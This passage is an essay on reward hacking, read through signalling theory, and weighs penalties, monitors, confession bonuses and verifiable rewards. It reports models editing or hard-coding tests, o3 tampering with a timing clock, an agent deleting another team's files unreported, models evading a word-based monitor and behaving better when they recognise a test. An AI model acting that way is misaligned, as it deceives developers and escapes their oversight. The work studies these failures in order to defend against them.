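If deception has to carry a penalty, employers need some way to impose one once writing a false signal takes almost no effort. Recruiters who can't recognise AI-written letters can't penalise them without also penalising honest applicants. Employers did notice that the deterrent had gone, presumably because they had heard of ChatGPT or were suddenly receiving many polished letters.

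The proxy treadmill describes these events well. The marginal cost of the signal fell, which Harris's framework allows. Scores then inflated, and employers turned to other proxies. But unlike McCoy and Haig's females, employers didn't keep the old test. Tailoring stopped affecting job offers within months, perhaps because an employer gains nothing from hiring the people other employers prefer.

### Whether past reviews are harder to fake

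Employers on Freelancer.com turned partly to workers' reputations. After the tool's launch, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%, though the score's link with job offers hardly changed. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation one standard deviation better was worth about $28 to employers before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024.

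Reviews are probably harder to fake. They come from employers who paid for a job, and a long record takes many jobs to build, so a faker would need accomplices willing to put money through the site. Reputation also still predicted five-star completions in 2024 about as well as before, whereas tailoring did not.

But the site lists applicants in order of reputation score. An employer with too many applications to read may start at the top and stop early, which would favour workers with good reviews even if the employer had never considered how reliable reviews are. The site could test this by shuffling the order for a random group of employers.

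Even reliable reviews don't replace what letters revealed about workers' ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation, country and speed of applying together explain only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals signalled. Reviews also don't help newcomers, and 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site before.

Other parts of a worker's record may be losing value too. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied Upwork, a similar site. They found that after ChatGPT's release, clients gave less weight to the information in workers' profiles and more to price in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Clients may trust profiles less, or they may care less about skill when AI can do much of the work.

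Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* recommends references from former employers. It doesn't matter if AI wrote the reference, as long as the former employer stands by it. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A trial like this is hard to fake because the employer sees some of the actual work. But an employer with 63 applicants can try out only a few of them, and has to choose them by some other proxy.

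## Whether added costs can keep an AI from exploiting its reward

Employers had to cope with the letters that AI made easy to write. An AI developer, however, can penalize anything a computer can measure, and so could try to make deception costly through the reward signal.

### From signallers to ways of behaving

In training, the model is the signaller, and the process that scores its outputs is the receiver. The closest equivalent to a signaller's type is the way the model behaves. Given a programming task, a model might write a working program or alter the tests so that anything passes, and the developer would see a pass in both cases.

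Many training methods work by comparison. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This is a little like natural selection, in which a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than average.

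The developer's problem is easier than a peahen's. A peahen's preference for healthy mates can't make a sickly peacock healthy, but a model isn't permanently honest or dishonest. It can exploit one task and do the next one properly, and training changes how often it does each. The developer therefore doesn't have to sort honest models from dishonest ones, as long as real work scores better than exploits.

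Costs are harder to arrange for an AI than in biology, though. A heavy ornament burdens a weak animal whether or not anyone is watching, but effort lowers a model's reward in training only if the scoring process deducts something for it. Every added cost therefore has to be measured, and a model may learn to exploit that measurement too.

### Charges that fall on every behaviour

Suppose a developer deducts 5 points from every attempt. The group's average also falls by 5, so each attempt is as far above or below the average as before, and GRPO changes the model as it would have without the deduction. Likewise, a uniform cost never separated the able from the less able in the two-type game.

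Penalising effort could even backfire. If a real solution takes 10,000 words of reasoning and an exploit takes 500, a penalty per word favours the exploit. Demanding long, laborious answers, in the spirit of Zahavi, would help only if exploits were harder to pad than real solutions. These are inferences from the theory, but they suggest that building waste into a reward is a bad idea.

### How large a penalty has to be

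A penalty that falls mainly on exploits is more promising. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, real work passes 30% of the time and an exploit passes 90% of the time. Audits penalise 10% of exploits and, by mistake, 2% of real work. If the penalty is P, the average scores are:

- real work: 0.3 − 0.02P
- exploit: 0.9 − 0.1P

Real work does better if 0.08P is more than 0.6, so the penalty P must be more than 7.5 times the reward. In general, the ratio of penalty to reward must exceed the difference in pass rates divided by the difference in how often audits penalise the two behaviours.

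| Share of exploits penalised | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 times the reward |
| 10% | 7.5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 3% | 60 times |
| 2% | No penalty works |

At 2%, audits penalise real work as often as exploits, so the penalty is another uniform charge. Below 2%, a larger penalty makes exploiting more attractive relative to real work.

A very large penalty causes another problem if the model can give up and score 0, because real work averages less than 0 once the penalty is above 15. If audits catch only 5% of exploits, the penalty has to be above 20 to make exploiting worse than real work, but at that level giving up is better than either. With these numbers, real work can be the best of the three options only if audits catch more than 6% of exploits. Hurd's conditions for honest signalling have the same form, because the cost has to deter dishonest signallers without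 deterring honest ones.

The developer can also make real work more rewarding, for example by choosing easier tasks. If real work passed 80% of the time, a penalty of 1.25 would be enough with audits that catch 10% of exploits.

But the 10% is an average over many kinds of exploit. If audits catch half of the exploits that delete a test but only 1% of those that recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers, training will tend to remove the first kind and leave the second. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from the least detectable exploit the model can find.

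### An experiment that varied the penalty

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of different sizes on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that they trained with GRPO to solve programming problems. Each attempt scored 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing, minus a monitor's suspicion score (from 0 to 1) multiplied by a penalty weight. Their own monitor reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes code. They compared it with a "self-report probe", which adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" to the finished work, then reads the activations after that answer.

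A separate language model judged whether each passing solution was a cheat, for example one that rewrote tests or hard-coded outputs. The table gives results on problems outside the training set, from the first 120 steps of training.

| Penalty weight | Cheating among passes, activation monitor | Cheating among passes, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, activation monitor | Honest passes per attempt, self-report probe |
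|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

These results fit the calculation above. When a monitor catches nearly every exploit and rarely flags real work, the penalty only has to exceed the difference in pass rates, which is at most 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that a detected cheat can still score better than an honest failure when the penalty weight is 1 or less. With longer training at a weight of 1, cheating fell to zero under the activation monitor but was still 51% under the self-report probe.

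Under strong penalties, the model also produced more honest solutions rather than simply giving up. Some of these passed the visible tests but were still wrong, so the gain was smaller than the table suggests. Honest solutions that also passed a hidden set of tests rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%.

On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits were poor at spotting failed ones. Most of these monitors rated failed exploits as less suspicious than other attempts at the same problem. A failed exploit that escapes the penalty scores 0, the same as an honest failure, so training does not favour the honest attempt.

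One penalty failed to keep cheating down. It used a simple monitor based on which words and symbols appeared in the code. By step 240, the model was writing cheats with few comments, and 339 of 344 scored below 0.5 on the monitor's scale. Cheating had risen back to 46% of passing solutions in training. The activation monitor, which was not used in that training run, flagged 96% of the cheats. The penalty had not shrunk, but the model had found exploits that rarely incurred it, a rapid case of the proxy treadmill in which the monitor was the proxy.

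When collecting their data, Jiang and colleagues told the model to get the tests to pass "by any means necessary". With an earlier prompt, which said only that the model couldn't change the tests, it didn't cheat in any of 160 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about removing cheating that a prompt has encouraged than about how often cheating arises. A more capable model, or one trained for much longer than 360 steps, might also learn to evade the activation monitor.

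### Penalties written during training

A developer can't write a penalty for an exploit that nobody has thought of. Baldo and colleagues therefore had a language model write penalties during training. The main reward came from a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Every five steps, the language model read 32 answers and could add one new penalty for a pattern that the reward model seemed to reward. A third model then deducted 0.5 from an answer's reward for each penalised pattern it contained.

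Without these penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. In a clinical counselling task, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a creative writing task, nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Without penalties, the counselling model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training. With them, it finished at 3.80. On the writing benchmark, the final scores were 54.8 without penalties and 60.5 with them.

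The females McCoy and Haig describe also add new tests when old ones stop working, but this system can drop a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it. The list still tended to grow, because the most common patterns became rarer without disappearing. Retraining the reward model on the patterns the penalty writer found didn't stop the exploitation either. Baldo and colleagues used only one penalty size, so their results don't show how much the size mattered. The benchmarks they use to measure quality are also proxies.

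### Charging for drift from the original model

Developers often add a different cost, which rises as training moves the model away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the trained model produces, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is than it was under the original model, then average over outputs. Training then maximises

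average reward − β × KL,

where β sets the size of the charge. The hope is that a reward model makes smaller errors on outputs like those it learned from.

This charge targets unfamiliar behaviour rather than deception. A brilliant new solution incurs it, while an exploit that the original model already used now and then may incur very little. If the model chooses between real work and an exploit, maximising the expression above gives

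new odds of exploiting = original odds × exp(score advantage ÷ β).

In the earlier example, the exploit's score advantage is 0.6 before any penalty. Suppose the original model uses the exploit in one of every 1,000 tasks. With β at 0.3, the trained model uses it in about 0.7% of tasks. With β at 0.1, it does so in 29%, and with β at 0.05, in more than 99%. A larger β therefore keeps the exploitation rate closer to the original model's, but it holds back useful improvements just as strongly.

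Jiang and colleagues report training without a monitor at two values of β, which in GRPO normally sets the weight of the KL penalty. Cheating made up 91% of passes at 0.0001 and 85% at 0.1, so raising β a thousandfold made little difference.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a more extreme failure. The paper treats the reward as the goal plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a model can in principle achieve an enormous average reward with almost no KL penalty and no gain in the goal.

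It does this by very rarely producing outputs with extremely high scores and otherwise behaving as before. The next table compares two ways of raising the average reward by at least 10. The original model scores above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Rare outputs used | How often the model produces them | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
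| Scores above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Scores above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the exploits become rarer and more extreme, whereas with a light tail it stays at about 10 because extreme outputs were already so improbable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to the goal, and there is no upper limit to how well the goal can be achieved, relaxing the KL penalty improves performance on the goal without limit.

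They examined two open reward models and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A language model that produced their best example 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. Even where a catastrophic strategy exists, training may never find it. A reward that is always either 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, although it can still be exploited in ordinary ways.

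Light tails aren't a guarantee either, because in practice errors are probably related to the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the error is light-tailed but large errors occur only in mediocre outputs, so selecting for very high scores selects mediocre outputs. By contrast, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that pursuing the proxy keeps improving the goal when goal and error together follow a bell-shaped distribution and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and pursuing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. Whether the highest-scoring mistakes are also bad outputs matters at least as much as how large the mistakes can get.

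### A penalised reward is still a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever path training takes. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy's average value while lowering the goal's.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never goes to a result the owner likes less, as long as the robot doesn't leave to chance whether it cleans a room.

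The reversals return once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the goal. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the goal. The worse robot therefore scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal gives all behaviour the same score. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, but it is relevant to language models because they choose their words partly at random.

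A reward minus a penalty is still a reward, so the theorem also applies to penalised rewards. A penalty can therefore make an imperfect proxy unhackable only if it removes the imperfection completely.

The definition is very strict, so this is less serious than it sounds. A reversal counts even if it would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the goal. They also prove that for any finite set of behaviours that don't all have the same effects, there are nontrivial unhackable proxies that differ from the goal. The standard in signalling theory is lower, requiring only that no signaller can gain by faking. With a penalty of 8 in the audit example, real work beats the exploit even though the reward remains hackable in the strict sense.

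The damage also depends on how far the neglected qualities can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which limited resources produce happiness and beauty, and total value is their sum. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who started with 2. If we add a rule that beauty can't fall below 3, maximising happiness gives a total of about 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. A minimum standard can therefore bring the result close to what a perfect reward would achieve, but someone still has to measure whether outputs meet it.

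### Qualities that nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model reward hacking as neglect of qualities that the evaluation doesn't measure. In their model, an AI divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which are measured. It responds partly to the evaluation and partly to the developer's real goal. They prove that the AI never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than the developer would want, and that the overall result is worse than it could be.

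For example, suppose correctness and security matter equally in a program, and the benefit from each rises with the square root of the effort put into it. The evaluation measures only correctness. If the AI gives equal weight to the evaluation and the real goal, it puts 80% of its effort into correctness and 20% into security, when an even split would be best. Tripling the reward for correctness changes the split to 94% and 6%. Penalizing incorrect programs more heavily would not improve security unless the evaluation also measured it.

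Wang and Huang add that giving an AI more tools creates more to check, because tools interact. If every pair interacts, there are 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. With five checks per tool, the share of qualities checked falls from 91% to 10%. Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of reward hacking grows without bound as tools are added.

The fall in coverage is plausible, but Wang and Huang's proof doesn't establish that conclusion. In their model, an AI whose work nobody measured would divide its effort exactly as the developer wanted, because no evaluation would pull its effort elsewhere. If we extend the example to many equally important qualities, the loss peaks at about 6% of the achievable value when a third of them are measured, and it shrinks as coverage falls further. Wang and Huang also conjecture that sufficiently capable AIs will start to make their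 work harder to evaluate. In the audit example, this would lower the detection rate from 10% towards 2%.

### Gaming ability and high stakes

Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) gives a reason to be cautious about raising the penalty when audits catch few exploits. In their model, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise that action to impress. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

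Spence's model avoids this problem because able workers find the signal less costly. When some people are good at producing a signal but lack the quality it is supposed to show, raising the stakes can make the signal less reliable.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a decision-maker sees a score equal to

natural action + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is now how strongly the decision depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. Suppose m is 1, and natural action and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The decision-maker wants to estimate the natural action.

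| How strongly the decision depends on the score (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 1 |
| 0.59 (the best choice) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where repeated re-estimation settles) | 0.32 |
| 1 (trusts it as if nobody were gaming) | 1 |

Trusting the score completely is as bad as ignoring it. A decision-maker who keeps updating the rule to fit the latest data ends up at 0.68, which still relies on the score too much. Committing to a weaker response reduces gaming and makes the score more informative. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws similar advice from research on contracts. For example, a strong reward for speed in a self-driving car could outweigh a weaker and less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

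Applying this to penalties is an inference, since Frankel and Kartik model people and firms. A penalty of 20 times the reward makes the audit the measurement that matters most in training, so exploits that evade the audit also gain the largest advantage. The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that m matters a lot here. At a weight of 10, the model learned to evade the word-based monitor, but the activation monitor still kept cheating near zero after 360 steps at the same weight.

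### Accepting correction as a costly signal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also propose using costly signalling to tell whether an AI is aligned. An AI is aligned to the extent that it correctly estimates what people want. If a human replaces the AI's choice with a different one, a badly aligned AI loses more by its own standards than a well-aligned one. Willingness to ask for human input might therefore be a sign of alignment.

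Suppose an aligned robot would have chosen what the human chooses, so it loses nothing when the human intervenes. A misaligned robot values its own plan at 10 and the human's at 3, so it loses 7. If being trusted is worth 5 to either robot, only the aligned one gains by inviting intervention. This is a good design on the modern view of signalling, because the honest signaller bears no cost.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that counting requests for input probably wouldn't work. An AI that disagrees with people about one decision in ten could ask about the other nine and look very cooperative. They suggest a better design would take account of which actions the AI asks about. People could also choose which decisions to review.

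A harder problem is that the misaligned AIs the test should catch may have the most to gain from winning trust by deception. If such an AI expects trust to bring it freedom worth 50 later, it will accept a loss of 7 now to pass the test. The proposal seems safest if passing never exempts an AI from later correction.

### Making an honest report the easier course

Another option is to make confessing the model's best choice after it exploits a task. This could work because checking a confession is often easier than finding an exploit unaided. Suppose auditors find 10% of exploits on their own but can confirm 95% of those that the model points out. After each task the model reports whether it took a shortcut, and it earns a bonus of 1 if the auditors accept the report. A model that took a shortcut gets the bonus 90% of the time if it denies this and 95% of the time if it confesses. A model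 that did the work properly also does best by telling the truth, because auditors wrongly accuse it only 2% of the time and would rarely confirm a false confession.

Honest reporting is then the better choice for both behaviours, even if audits miss most exploits. But the margin for the exploiter is only 0.05, so the developer has to be careful about penalising confessed exploits. If a discovered exploit carries a penalty of 8, the average penalty for hiding one is 0.8, and the penalty for a confessed exploit has to stay below 0.85, because a harsher one would train the model to deny its exploits.

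This arithmetic assumes that the model can't satisfy auditors with misleading reports. A model might, for instance, confess to a minor shortcut and leave out a serious one. An auditor who stopped looking after that confession would reward a misleading report.

### Separating the size of a penalty from its reliability

Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, but their monitor scored every attempt. A developer whose audits catch only one exploit in ten needs to know whether a large, rare penalty works as well as a small, reliable one. Researchers could test this with the same set-up by randomly ignoring most of the monitor's scores. Some training runs would deduct 2 points for every detected cheat, others 20 points for one in ten, and others 200 points for one in a hundred. The average penalty would be the same, so the audit calculation predicts the same amount of cheating. If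 cheats that evade the monitor became more common as the penalty grew, that would support the worry about high stakes.

Further runs could separate the cost of honesty from the cost of deception, as the Budapest experiment partly did with students. One set would deduct 0.2 from the reward for every attempt, and another only for attempts that cheat. Zahavi's principle gives some reason to expect that making honest work more costly would help, while the two-type game predicts no benefit. The experimenters would have to judge the results with hidden tests and a monitor not used in training, because a model that had learned to fool the training monitor would look honest to it.

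## Rewards that are hard to fake: program tests, proof checkers and physical measurements

Some rewards are meant to work like index signals, so that the only practical way to raise the score is to do the task. A developer doesn't need to penalise an exploit that can't raise the score. As with a stag's roar, it helps to ask what the signaller would have to change to break the link, which here is between the AI's work and its score.

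That link has three steps. First, someone writes down what they want, for example as instructions for a program or as a mathematical statement. Then some process checks the work against what they wrote. Finally, a computer records the result as the reward. If any step is weak, an AI can raise its score without doing the task.

| Step | Program tests | Proof checker | Physical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
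| Writing down the goal | Instructions may leave out qualities such as security | The formal statement may not say what its author meant | The measured quantity may not be the one that matters |
| Checking the work | Tests try only some inputs | The checker examines every step | The reading may respond to other things too |
| Recording the result | The AI may be able to alter the tests or the scoring | The AI may be able to alter the checker or its output | The AI may be able to alter the instrument |

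### Training on automatically checked answers

Many developers train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a maths problem, the computer compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Pleasing wording doesn't raise the reward, because it doesn't depend on a reward model's prediction of what people would like.

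Tests cover only a few of the inputs a program will receive. A program that only stores the expected answers to twenty tests will pass them all, just as a working program would. If the model can't see the tests, writing a working program is normally the easiest way to pass them. If it can see them, storing the answers may be easier, and if it can edit the test files, changing the tests may be easier still.

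### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts by giving them tasks that could not be passed honestly. The researchers took short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions asked for a function that recognises prime numbers, an altered test might require it to reject 7. The models being tested were told to follow the instructions if the tests conflicted with them, and not to change the tests, so any pass was an exploit.

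When one test had a wrong expected answer, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. The next table compares GPT-5 with o3, another OpenAI model, on a second version in which the tests contradicted each other.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| SWE-bench, with an option to stop and call a person | 9% | 12% |
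| LiveCodeBench, loose instructions | 92% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |

Honest work always failed here, so these rates are closer to measuring what a model does when only an exploit will pass. They don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary tasks. Both changes that reduced cheating gave the model an alternative to it. The strict instructions told it to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, and the other change let it hand the task back to a person. Being able to hand the task back made much less difference to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

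Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided that loss. This worked well for Opus 4.1, because Claude models cheated mostly by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including some that required no editing, such as recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer.

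METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers tasks that do have honest solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that an early version of o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. The rate on a set of AI research tasks was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. METR suggests that this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, though those tasks may also have been harder.

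Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these exploits. After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Warnings didn't reduce the exploits on one task for which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures. In 20 runs of each prompt, o3 planned to exploit the scoring 80% of the time without a warning, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. The warnings may have failed because, unlike the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench, they didn't offer another acceptable way to finish.

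Learning to exploit tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero's summary of *From Shortcuts to Sabotage*, Anthropic's November 2025 study of production training, models that learned to exploit their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It helped more to tell models during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable, so that models that did so were still following instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. The method limits the harm from a bad proxy, but the reward remains as easy to exploit as before.

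### Rates in 2026

Developers publish similar tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, warning against cheating | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using software on a screen, no warning | 13.3% | 24.0% |
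| Using software on a screen, warning against cheating | 3.8% | 31.6% |

By the end of the year, some models very rarely cheated on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released the same month, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

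A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), described as very tentative work, tested models on tasks with planted shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one task, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

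Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made behaviour better or worse. If models cheat less when they recognise a test, the published cheating rates understate how often they cheat elsewhere. A cheating rate is also a proxy, and a developer could lower it without making the model more honest in ordinary use.

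It's also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero found that cheating increased with capability on some benchmarks and decreased on at least one. There is better evidence that exploits have become more elaborate. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution rather than deriving one. When Qwen's developers blocked some routes to outside code, the agents tried other commands. Tools that help a model do real work may also give it more ways to find the answers.

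### Why proof checkers are harder to fool

Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Every step has to follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a small set of rules. Lean's kernel, a small program, applies these rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Passing a proof checker is much stronger evidence than passing a program test. A program that adds up the first *n* odd numbers could be right for twenty values of *n* and wrong for the next, whereas a proof that the sum is always *n*² covers every value. It also doesn't matter how the AI found the proof, because even a proof found by accident establishes its theorem. A program that stores the expected answers can fake a pass on its tests, but it will fail on other inputs.

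The checking can still go wrong, because Lean lets users leave a step unproved or add assumptions, and the kernel could contain a bug. But Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and people can repeat the check with a separately written kernel on a machine the AI can't reach.

In November 2026, AI systems produced Lean-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, with a version for Lean. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

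A day later, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and Lean accepted that proof too, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The conjecture was that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

A weak proxy would be most likely to fail on problems like these, where honest success is extremely hard. GPT-5 passed most of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in one version of ImpossibleBench, but these systems passed Lean's checks by proving the theorems. Still, supplying the reward throughout training is a harder test of Lean than checking a finished proof, because a model might make millions of attempts and training would reinforce exploiting any flaw it found in the checker.

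### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean doesn't check that a formal statement matches its author's intention. One way to say that there are infinitely many primes is "for every number *N*, there is a prime larger than *N*". If the author forgets "larger than *N*", the statement only requires a prime to exist, so giving 2 as an example proves it.

A mistake in a formal statement can earn an AI rewards if it makes the statement too easy to prove. A mistake that makes the statement too strong often makes it false, so no proof will pass. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements are trivial by mistake, and an AI proves those 5 and 40 of the other 95. One in nine of its proofs is then worthless. If the problems are so hard that it proves only 5 of the other 95, half of its proofs are worthless. Developers therefore have more reason to check the statements when they train an AI on very hard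 problems.

Statements are usually much shorter than proofs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The original proof is more than a hundred pages long, but the theorem fits on one line and mentions only whole numbers, so a reader can quickly confirm that Lean checked the right claim. A badly chosen definition in the middle of the proof can't make the theorem false. The statement VP ≠ VNP takes more care to check, because it includes the definitions of VP and VNP, which a specialist has to verify.

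Proofs about software have the same weakness. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but the purpose of most programs is harder to specify.

### Physical measurements

Instruments can measure many things that developers want, such as the strength of a material or the speed of a program. For example, an AI that runs a chemistry laboratory might earn its reward for producing a drug, with an instrument estimating the yield from how much light of a certain colour a sample absorbs. The AI could raise the reading by making more of the drug, but also by making a by-product that absorbs the same light or by altering the instrument's calibration.

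The by-product fakes the measured quantity by actually making the sample absorb more light, while changing the calibration is tampering. Locking the calibration would prevent the tampering but wouldn't affect the by-product. A second instrument that identifies molecules by mass could detect the by-product, but it wouldn't help if the AI could rewrite both instruments' readings.

In one of METR's tests, o3 clearly tampered with the clock used to measure its program's speed. The task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3 instead returned an answer the scoring program had already calculated and disabled the mechanism that made the clock wait for the chip to finish, so its program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

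A measurement can also be accurate without showing that the goal was met. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. This did free up the space, so a reward based on free space would have given the agent full credit.

Rogero recalls two older examples from robotics, both from a 2020 survey by DeepMind. In one, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grasped the ball. In the other, a simulated body moved by exploiting a bug in the simulator instead of walking. Training on physical robots removes exploits like the second, which depend on errors in the simulated physics. The claw's trick could work just as well in the real world, because it depends on where the observer is looking from.

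Rogero's survey also includes a program trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. It partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The scans were accurate, but they also carried information about something other than the patient's lungs, and the program did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Testing on scans from hospitals outside the training data can expose this kind of shortcut.

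Measurements can mislead even when nobody sets out to exploit them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on language models for the research group Epoch AI. It set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and then it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reward for striking results would have reinforced this mistake. Requiring someone else to reproduce the result with a different set-up would probably have prevented that.

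### What a tight link leaves out

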